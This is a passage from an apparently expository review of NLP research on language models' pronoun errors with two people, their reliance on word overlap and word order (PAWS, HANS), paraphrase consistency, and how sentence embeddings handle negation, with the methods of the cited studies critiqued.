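The smaller models often seem to have defaulted to one pronoun. When the text mentioned two people, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 91% of the items where the answer was a form of "he" and 4% of those where it was a form of "they". Llama 3.1 8B got 97% of the "they" items right and 24% of the "she" items. The order of difficulty that Gautam and colleagues found in 2024 therefore doesn't hold for every model.

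Trinley and colleagues cite *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the task is still hard for advanced models. *Agree to Disagree?* offers little support for this, because it used only the RUFF items about one person. It does raise a problem with how RUFF scores answers. Subramonian and colleagues compared the pronoun a model rated most probable with the one it used when it continued the text freely. Across three collections of pronoun tests and six models, the two methods disagreed in 20.2% of cases about whether the model had made a mistake.

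Two of the researchers read 2,400 of the continuations and found one reason for this. The models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, which avoids the mistake. A model that does badly on RUFF may therefore do better in its own writing. But the researchers also noticed that models tended to give everyone in a scene the same pronoun, so that a "she" doctor would talk to a "she" patient. They didn't count how often this happened.

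Ordinary texts about one main person cause much less trouble, as long as they contain a gendered pronoun. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy. When the original called the person "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a "he" or "she" that matched a stereotype. One of the stranger errors did involve two people. GPT-4o rewrote a text in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband" and changed the phrase to "her husband", apparently treating anyone with a husband as a woman.

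None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, which may well handle two people better.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

The wrong answers suggest that models copy recent pronouns and follow stereotypes, but they don't show whether separate processes inside the model are responsible. Trinley and colleagues looked for three such processes. In their main example, the introduction is "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day". A customer then appears, who felt energetic because "she had slept deeply". The task sentence is "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". Each process gives a different answer:

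| Process | How it finds a pronoun | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Retrieves the pronoun that the text has linked to the technician | they |
| Recency | Repeats the latest pronoun | she |
| Stereotype | Uses the pronoun that the model links to technicians in general | he |

The researchers measured each model's stereotypes separately by giving it the task sentence alone. Some of the results were hardly stereotypes. For example, the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse and secretary, so its choice did not depend on the job.

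#### Swapping one process at a time

Trinley and colleagues tested for each process with a version of Distributed Alignment Search, the method Yoon and colleagues used to separate a question's category from its answer. After finding directions for each process, they replaced the first item's values along those directions with a second item's and checked whether the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted.

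This is only informative if the processes disagree about the second item. The researchers therefore built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 pairs each. In each dataset, two processes give the same answer for the second item and the one under test gives a different answer:

| Process under test | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Recency | he | she | he |
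| Binding | she | he | he |

In the examples that the paper prints for the last two rows, the second item doesn't mention the customer, so the latest pronoun in it is the technician's own and recency would give the same answer as binding. The datasets can separate the processes only if the actual items include the missing sentence about the customer.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer:

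$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{answer after swap } i = \text{predicted answer } i)$$

If the hypothesis predicts "she" for 100 swaps and the model outputs "she" after 80 of them, the IIA is 0.8. The IIA measures how well the directions control the model's output, not how often the model is right.

In the six models that the researchers studied this way, each process scored as follows on the dataset meant to isolate it:

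| Process | Lowest IIA | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Binding | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Stereotype | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The evidence is strongest for recency. The small OLMo model, which uses "he" for everyone, scores 0.38, hardly better than picking one of three pronouns at random.

Trinley and colleagues then tried each set of directions on the datasets for the other processes. Recency was clearly separate. In Gemma 2 9B, the recency directions scored 0.99 on the recency data, 0.12 on the binding data and 0.00 on the stereotype data. Binding and stereotype were not cleanly separable, because their directions tended to do well or badly on the same data. In Qwen2.5 7B, the binding directions scored 0.94 on the stereotype data, higher than the 0.81 of the stereotype directions. This makes some sense, since both processes look up a pronoun linked to an occupation and differ only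 in whether the link comes from the text or from training.

#### How the three combine

No process explained the answers by itself, so the researchers combined them in a simple formula. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict. The score of a pronoun a is then

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbb{1}(a = g) + w_R[r]\,\mathbb{1}(a = r) + w_S[s]\,\mathbb{1}(a = s)$$

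The weights w set the strength of each process. Recency and stereotype have a separate weight for each pronoun. If the weights for the item about the technician are 1 for binding, 2 for recency and 0.5 for stereotype, "they" scores 1, "she" 2 and "he" 0.5. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 23%, 63% and 14%, so this imaginary model would give the technician the customer's pronoun.

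According to Trinley and colleagues, such mixtures explain 91.5% to 99.5% of the ten models' behaviour. This figure measures how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's (1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence), not how often the formula predicts the model's answer correctly. The measure is lenient. If a model's probabilities were the 23%, 63% and 14% of the example, a formula that gave every pronoun one third would still score about 93%. The models' probabilities also came from runs in which the researchers had pasted values from one item into another, not from ordinary answers.

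Removing both recency and stereotype from the formula usually reduced the fit most, while removing binding made little difference and sometimes improved it. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding contributes little, but this is hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5 72B's score of 82% on items about two people. Recency always gives the wrong answer on those items and stereotype usually does, so the model must use the introduction to some extent. The formula may understate binding because there are only three pronouns. If recency and stereotype favor two different wrong pronouns, negative weights for both would leave the correct one with the highest score.

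#### Two ways to copy a pronoun

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that copy the pronoun to the blank. A few heads seem to copy the pronoun that belongs to the occupation. When the researchers switched off 11 of them in OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 80% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads had no effect. But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only four points with either choice of heads. Copying the latest pronoun seems to involve many heads, each with a small effect.

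In two models, switching off the heads that copy recent pronouns raised accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B went from 46% to 90% with just one head switched off. Llama 3.1 8B improved by either 28 or 40 points; the paper's figures are inconsistent. Trinley and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of copying compete, and that removing the wrong kind let the models answer correctly.

That would resemble Zhou and colleagues' finding that late attention heads spoil a correct negation. But in the paper's example for this experiment, the customer comes first and the technician second, so the latest pronoun is the right answer and a head that copied it would do no harm. Unless the real prompts had a different order, something else must explain the improvement. Each result also rests on only 50 prompts.

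### Possible remedies

If recency and binding compete, a remedy could weaken recency or strengthen binding. Switching off heads is the most direct way to weaken recency, but so far it is only an experiment. It lowered accuracy in the other four models, including a fall from 80% to 44% in the smallest OLMo, and nobody checked how it affected the rest of a model's writing. This matters because copying a recent pronoun is usually right when a text is about one person.

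Gautam and colleagues suggest strengthening binding by having models explicitly track which pronoun each person uses. They cite earlier systems that wrote better stories when they tracked their characters, but did not test the idea on RUFF.

Asking a model to reason step by step might have a similar effect, since the model could list the people and their pronouns before answering. Gautam and colleagues tried this with FLAN-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, and the results got worse. The model usually answered immediately instead of working through the text, and its final answer sometimes differed from its first.

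Training a model to reason works better. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models before and after DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, most of them mathematics, code and logic. Accuracy on six sets of pronoun questions, including RUFF with and without a distractor, rose by an average of 31% in relative terms, which would take a model from 40% to about 52%. On RUFF items about two people, most of the trained models still did only slightly better than choosing at random between the two pronouns in the text.

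Part of this gain had little to do with reasoning. Before DeepSeek's training, five of the six models had no instruction training and often failed to give a usable answer. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, already had instruction training, and it got worse on RUFF items about one person. Gautam also looked at versions of the Qwen models that had received ordinary instruction training instead, which helped more on the pronoun-fidelity tests than DeepSeek's training did.

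A simpler option would be to repeat the accountant's pronoun just before the model has to use it, so that the most recent pronoun is the correct one. Subramonian and colleagues found that models used a person's pronoun more consistently after the text had used it correctly one more time. Their texts mentioned only one person, so we don't yet know whether a reminder about the accountant would outweigh a sentence about the taxpayer.

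## Sentences with the same words in a different order

Word order can change the meaning of a sentence as much as "not" can. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys, while "flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings. BERT classified 33.5% of one set of these pairs correctly after ordinary training, and 85.0% after training on similar pairs.

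### Making the pairs

Developers often used Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, to train programs to recognise paraphrases. Only about 1,000 of those pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. A program could therefore learn that questions with the same words mean the same thing, whatever their order.

To produce counterexamples, Zhang and colleagues swapped words in sentences from Quora and Wikipedia:

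1. A program labels each word or phrase by type, such as adjective, verb or place name.
2. It rearranges the words but keeps the sequence of types, so "New York" can trade places with "Florida" but not with "flights".
3. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best new sentence if it is nearly as probable as the original.

Swapping two words turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Most swaps change the meaning, so the researchers also needed paraphrases. They used a program to translate Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept versions that shared most of their words with the original. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases.

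People corrected or rejected badly formed sentences produced by swapping words. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing, and the researchers used only pairs on which at least four agreed. In one excluded pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second was why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music. Two of the five people thought these were the same question, so too few agreed for the pair to be used.

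### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the ordinary Quora pairs, then trained them again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (almost no word order) | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| DecAtt (matches words, ignores order) | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
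| BiLSTM (reads words in sequence) | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| DIIN (small network that compares the sentences in detail) | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Only about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases. A program that always answered "same meaning" would score about 31%, close to what all the models scored at first. Always answering "different" would score about 69%, so DecAtt may have learned little more than to switch its usual answer to "different". BERT's 85% is a real improvement, but smaller than the rise from 33.5% suggests. BERT still got 90.5% of the ordinary pairs right, so its improvement didn't come only from answering "different" more often.

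The gains carried over only partly from one source of sentences to another. The researchers used a score that is 100 if a model ranks every paraphrase above every non-paraphrase. Random ranking of the Wikipedia pairs would score about 44. DIIN scored 46.0 on them without PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora part of PAWS, and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia part. Even the 70.5 may overstate the model's ability, because the same swapping program produced most of the differences in meaning in both parts.

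### How overlap becomes a shortcut

A natural language inference (NLI) model that uses the overlap shortcut assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found that this assumption gives the right answer for 2,158 examples in the MNLI training data and the wrong answer for 261, an 89% success rate. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by adding a second shortcut, "negation means contradiction", while keeping the first.

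McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test with 30,000 items from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of them. BERT got 84% of the ordinary MNLI test right, but its scores on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut worked:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | BERT right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100 |
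| The senators were recommended by the managers. | The senators recommended the managers. | No | 0 |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0 |
| The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. | No | 6 |
| The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. | No | 39 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50 |

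The test is harder than it looks. Three linguists averaged 97%, but online workers averaged only 76%, even after the researchers excluded those who failed a simple control question. But the workers scored about the same on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), so they were not using the shortcut.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, because it had done well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require a model to tell the subject from the object. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on the test.

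### Which lessons carried over

BERT might have learned only the 30 templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some of them left out. These are BERT's scores on templates that it had not seen, in percent:

| Template left out | Entailed? | Ordinary training | With the other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | No | 0 | 100 |
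| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary" | No | 2 | 10 |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" / "The judges saw the athlete" | Yes | 98 | 20 |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100 | 3 |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100 | 0 |

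The last three rows suggest a less impressive explanation for the apparently perfect transfer in the first row. BERT had started to reject conclusions that do follow, probably because they resembled templates where the right answer was "no". McCoy and colleagues suggest this explanation for the passive sentences in the last row, since the training data still included many passives with the opposite answer.

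Some of the learning was more general. BERT handled new sentences that began with words such as "certainly" and "probably", whichever answer was right. It also improved greatly on short comparisons from another dataset, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. PAWS and HANS show that a transformer can learn to use word order, but high scores on one set of swaps are poor evidence that it has learned a general rule.

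Two copies of the same model can also learn different rules. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that versions of BERT with similar scores on the ordinary test varied widely on HANS. The shortcut is also hard to remove with general methods. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts and trains a model to rely on them less. It raised BERT's accuracy on overlap items with the answer "no" from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered its MNLI score by less than one point. But guessing would give 50%, and the 54.3% figure varied by about 19 points between runs.

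### Larger and newer models

Size alone did not solve the problem. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reported that MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested three Mistral models and Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters, and found that HANS could still be used to tell better models from worse ones. Very small models still do badly. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 52.3%, and amplifying some of its attention heads raised this only to 54.9%.

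*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses SugarCrepe++, a newer test similar to PAWS. Each item contains a description, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of the description's words but has a different meaning. A model passes if its vectors for the description and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

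The researchers tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two recent embedding models. The embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object, but struggled when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom. They were nearly perfect on another test, where the distractors mostly changed a name. These results concern the models' vectors, so a chatbot that reads both sentences and answers a question about them may do much better.

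### Brain scans and "the dog bit the man"

A study in the journal *eLife*, *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), shows how large that difference can be. A typical pair of its sentences is "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) introduces the study with a shorter example of its own, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

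The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, so that sentences within a group shared many words. They recruited 39 people and analysed the brain scans of 30, after excluding seven for low scores on attention questions and two for moving their heads. Each person read the sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow, and most saw every sentence four times.

Brain activity and model vectors are too different to compare directly, so Fodor and colleagues compared patterns of similarity. For each pair of sentences, they measured how alike the brain's two responses were and how alike a model's two representations were. They then calculated the correlation between these two sets of scores, allowing for sentence length. A separate group of 502 people rated the pairs for similarity of meaning. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs within the groups:

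| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid, with a separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The five transformers (ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings) rated sentences with swapped roles as more similar than people did. The hybrid compares the two sentences one role at a time, including the person who acts and the verb, so swapping roles lowers its similarity score.

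At least some language models can tell who did what. The hybrid relied on GPT-4, itself a transformer, to identify the roles. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than those of any model in the table. The researchers say that transformers can represent roles, and conclude only that the models' sentence vectors don't combine this information as the brain does.

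Even that narrower conclusion is uncertain. The correlations with brain activity are small, and the correlation for people's ratings is almost zero. By this measure, the hybrid matches brain activity better than people's judgements of meaning do. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time and the raters compared two.

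Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that in four language models, the overall similarity of two sentences hardly reflected whether they differed in who did what to whom, although some attention heads did track this. A model can therefore contain this information even if it has little effect on the vector that a search program would use.

### Same meaning, different verdict

PAWS can't reveal the opposite error, in which a model treats two wordings of one claim as different, because it contains no paraphrases that share few words (*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, 2026).

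*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tests six NLI models for this error. "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face". For items that an NLI model had judged correctly, the researchers used another language model to reword each hypothesis in five ways. They used a rewording only if the same NLI model judged that it and the original entailed each other. Two people checked 100 of the rewordings and found that 99% kept the meaning.

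On MNLI, at least one of the five rewordings changed the verdict in 12.9% of cases. The chance that any single rewording does so is lower, between 2.6% and 12.9%. On two collections that the models had not trained on, the average rate was 23.7%. But on one of these, ANLI, the models got only 27% to 53% right, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a rewording can easily change. On the other, SNLI, they got at least 84% right, and the rate was still 13% to 24%.

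Accuracy alone doesn't reveal such changes. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, therefore measured the chance that a model gets two wordings of a problem either both right or both wrong:

$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right]$$

θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, and the average is over all problems. Suppose a model is 80% accurate. If it gets every wording of eight out of ten problems right and every wording of the other two wrong, its consistency is 1. If it gets four out of five wordings right for every problem, its consistency is 0.68. Srikanth and colleagues tested models on 7,782 paraphrases written by people and found that pretraining on large amounts of text raised consistency a great deal, but further training on the task did not. No model they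 tested had both high accuracy and high consistency.

*Say It Another Way* (2025) reworded the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, and Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 81.4%. Some kinds of rewording still changed individual answers, but average accuracy doesn't show such changes when about as many answers become right as become wrong.

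## Why a statement and its denial get similar embeddings

Programs that compare large numbers of texts usually compare their embeddings instead of processing each pair of texts together. This saves a great deal of time, but a single word such as "not" may barely change an embedding.

### From many vectors to one

BERT produces a vector for every token, so an encoder built on it has to combine them. The usual method is to take the average. If the final vectors of a text's n tokens are h_1 to h_n, its embedding is

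$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

A program then compares two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching components of two vectors, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

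Averaging word vectors tends to give a statement and its denial similar embeddings, rather than opposite ones with a similarity of −1, because the two share most of their words. "The drug is safe for children" has six words, and its denial adds only "not". Suppose the six shared words keep their vectors, their average has length 1, and "not" has a vector of length 1 at right angles to that average. The similarity is then 6/√37, or 0.99. In a real encoder, "not" can also change the vectors of the other words through attention, which can lower the similarity much further, but the encoder has to learn to do this.

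Developers accept the loss of detail because processing texts in pairs is slow. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would mean running BERT on 49,995,000 pairs, which would take about 65 hours. Computing embeddings for 10,000 sentences took about five seconds, and comparing them took a hundredth of a second.

Similarity scores from averaging an ordinary BERT's vectors had an average correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings across seven tests. Averaging older, fixed word vectors gave 0.61. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT on natural language inference (NLI) data. BERT encoded the two sentences of each pair separately, and a small classifier used the embeddings to predict whether one entailed or contradicted the other. This training raised the average correlation to 0.75.

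### Where a cutoff makes the decision

Many programs turn the similarity score into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a fixed cutoff. Scott Frias, in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, lists several default settings, including those of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building software on language models:

| Task | Cutoff | Decision above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates (LangChain) | 0.95 | The document is redundant |
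| Reusing cached answers | 0.8 | An earlier answer will do |
| Grading answers (LlamaIndex) | 0.8 | The answer is correct |

A cache saves money by reusing a language model's earlier answer when a new question resembles an old one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of one customer who asks how to pause a subscription and another who asks how to cancel one. The questions get a high similarity score but need different answers. In their tests, a cache with a loose similarity cutoff gave wrong answers to between 11% and 34% of all requests. A human check found errors in the labels that define a wrong answer, so these figures are somewhat too high.

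A stricter cutoff reduces such errors but makes the cache less useful. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily and the best cutoff varied widely between stored questions.

### Matching "not guilty" with "innocent"

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, tested whether embeddings reflect the combined effect of a negation and an opposite. Their test, SemAntoNeg, has 3,152 items. Each consists of a sentence and three options, only one of which means the same. For "I am not guilty", the options are:

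| Option | Change | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| I am guilty. | Negation removed | 0.75 |
| I am not innocent. | Adjective replaced by its opposite | 0.60 |
| I am innocent. (correct) | Both | 0.40 |

A model passes if it embeds the correct option closest to the original sentence. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The correct option shares the fewest words with the original, so a program that chose the option with the most shared words would score zero.

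The 114 models scored between 0.0% and 93.6%. Their training made a large difference (accuracy in percent):

| Training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 1.9 | 81.2 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.0 | 79.9 |
| Predicting people's similarity ratings | 58.7 | 83.3 |
| NLI | 66.6 | 93.6 |

The most downloaded model in the collection scored 1.9%, and many models trained to match questions with web pages scored close to zero. Vahtola and colleagues found that the weaker paraphrase models usually chose the sentence that differed only by a "not".

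The NLI models succeeded even though a common NLI shortcut, "negation means contradiction", would rule out the correct option. That option contains a "not" exactly when the original doesn't. Vahtola and colleagues suggest that NLI data contain more negation than paraphrase data. The "contradiction" label may also help, since models learn from it to separate sentences about the same thing that can't both be true.

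SemAntoNeg covers only "not" with an adjective, and "good" appears in more than 270 of its sentences. A simple rule could solve it, as Vahtola and colleagues acknowledge, so it is useful only for testing models that haven't trained on it. Even so, a score of 93.6% is good evidence that a single averaged vector can represent this kind of negation.

### Adding "not" and adding "the"

In SemAntoNeg, wording and meaning always conflict. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) instead compares two changes of the same size, only one of which affects the meaning. It inserts a single word into Dutch and English sentences, either "not" or an article such as "the". A good encoder should move the embedding further for "not" than for the article.

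They plotted how often each similarity score occurred, with one curve for "not" and another for the articles, and called the result concept separation curves. The area that the two curves share measures how badly the encoder separates the two changes:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)$$

Here a_i and b_i are the heights of the two curves at score i, scaled so that each curve adds up to 1. An overlap of 0 means complete separation, and 1 means that the curves are identical. Some of the results were:

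| Model | Short Dutch job skills | Short English web sentences | English web sentences of all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (trained on Dutch) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Longer sentences were usually harder, as one would expect if a single word has less effect on a longer text.

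The result for TF-IDF raises doubts about the measure. TF-IDF only counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, yet on short sentences it separated the two changes better than most of the neural models. This is probably because "not" is rarer than "the" in these texts. An encoder could therefore do well by reacting more strongly to "not" without representing how it changes the meaning.

The MPNet result is also odd, because Keuren and colleagues found that many of its scores were close to −1 after they inserted either kind of word. They concluded that the model reacts to shifts in word position. But Truong and colleagues got a score of 0.81 from a version of MPNet for two sentences about global warming that differed much more, so a fault in the set-up could also explain the low scores. Keuren and colleagues also let the inserted words go anywhere in the sentence, which often made it ungrammatical.

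### Legal clauses with reversed meanings

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) used more natural changes. When software rewrites a law in simpler language, another program may check whether the meaning has stayed the same. Developers often validate this second program by confirming that it scores identical sentences highest and unrelated ones lowest. A program that only counts shared words would pass both tests.

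LexFlip adds a third check. It contains 373 pairs based on clauses from two Quebec laws, in French. Each pair has one small edit that changes the legal effect, such as "must" to "may", and the average Jaccard index is 0.93. The result is a margin, the share of a method's normal range that it uses for the edit:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s, s) - m(s, s')}{m(s, s) - m(s, u)}$$

Here m is the method's score, s is the original clause, s′ is the edited one, and u is an unrelated sentence. A method that treated the edited clause like an unrelated sentence would have a margin of 1, and one that didn't react at all would have a margin of 0. These are some of the average scores:

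| Method | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Jaccard index | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE embeddings | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (compares token vectors) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

The seven methods based on embeddings or token vectors had margins of 0.022 to 0.039, lower than the margin from counting shared words. The NLI model, which processes both sentences together, had a far larger margin. The judge's margin depended heavily on its prompt and rose to 0.687 with a simpler one.

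Baral points out that NLI training data contain many contrasts of this kind, so the NLI model may recognise the form of the edits and not their legal effect. Baral also notes that there are no harmless rewordings for comparison. If replacing a word with a synonym lowered the NLI score just as much, a margin of 0.670 would be weak evidence that the score reflects meaning. And a small margin for embeddings could be enough to detect a change in meaning if harmless rewordings moved them even less.

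### How wording gets mixed up with meaning

Frias argues that the missing comparison matters because people deny and agree in different ways. To deny a sentence, they usually add or change a word. To agree with it in fresh words, they replace most of them. Take "The drug is safe for children":

| Second sentence | Relation to the first | Shared words | Distinct words | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
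| The drug is not safe for children. | Denial | 6 | 7 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Kids can take this medicine without harm. | Agreement | 0 | 13 | 0 |

If a developer wrote test sentences in this natural way, most of the denials would have high overlap and most of the agreements would have low overlap. Overlap would be a confounder, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. If the encoder scored the denials higher, the developer couldn't tell whether the encoder had ignored "not" or had given a lot of weight to shared words. In Frias's material, the average Jaccard index was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

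*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this effect on a much larger scale. It tested 29 embedding models on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a foil, which had similar wording to the original but a different meaning. When the paraphrases came from PAWS and shared most of their words with the original, all but one of the models scored above 0.8 out of 1. When the paraphrases came from ChatGPT and shared far fewer words, only one model did, and the lowest score was 0.34. A program made the foils the same way both times, so the wording of the paraphrases probably explains much of the difference.

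But shared words don't explain every mistake. In Truong and colleagues' example, "Global warming is real" has the same word overlap (a Jaccard index of 0.5) with "Global warming is a hoax" as with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". MPNet still gave the hoax sentence a higher similarity score.

### Holding the overlap fixed

To measure how well a score separates two groups, Frias used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings:

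$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(s_i > d_j)$$

The s_i are the scores of the m pairs with the same meaning, and the d_j are the scores of the n pairs with opposite meanings. A tie counts as half. Suppose two same-meaning pairs score 0.70 and 0.85, and two opposite pairs score 0.80 and 0.90. The same-meaning pair scores higher in one of the four comparisons, 0.85 against 0.80, so the AUROC is 0.25. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, 1 means every same-meaning pair scores higher than every opposite pair, and 0 means the reverse.

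An AUROC doesn't depend on any cutoff, but it can still mislead if the two groups differ in wording. Frias therefore built a two-by-two design, in which every original sentence has four partners. For the sentence about the drug, they might be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The drug is indeed safe for children. | Kids can take this medicine without harm. |
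| Opposite meaning | The drug is not safe for children. | This medicine can harm kids. |

Both sentences in the left column have a Jaccard index of 0.86 with the original, and both in the right column have an index of 0. Comparing sentences within a column therefore holds the overlap fixed.

Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks: judging whether two hypotheses were the same, and whether a rewritten instruction still contained a constraint. A natural test, comparing the bottom left cell with the top right one, gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04. Comparisons within the columns gave AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.82, with a median of about 0.73 on each task.

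The common claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is too strong. When Frias compared total reversals with paraphrases that had equally similar wording, most of the encoders did better than chance, and the two strongest configurations reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. An AUROC near 0 when the overlap is unequal therefore doesn't show a complete failure to represent negation.

The same confounder, overlap in wording, misled Frias during the study. In all 180 cases of an early comparison, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating the sentence did. With the overlap held fixed, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

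*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found further evidence in encoders that match texts with images. Subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" gave vectors that pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. This resembles the negation signal that Yoon and colleagues found in models that generate text. The embeddings contain information about negation, but ordinary similarity scoring makes poor use of it.

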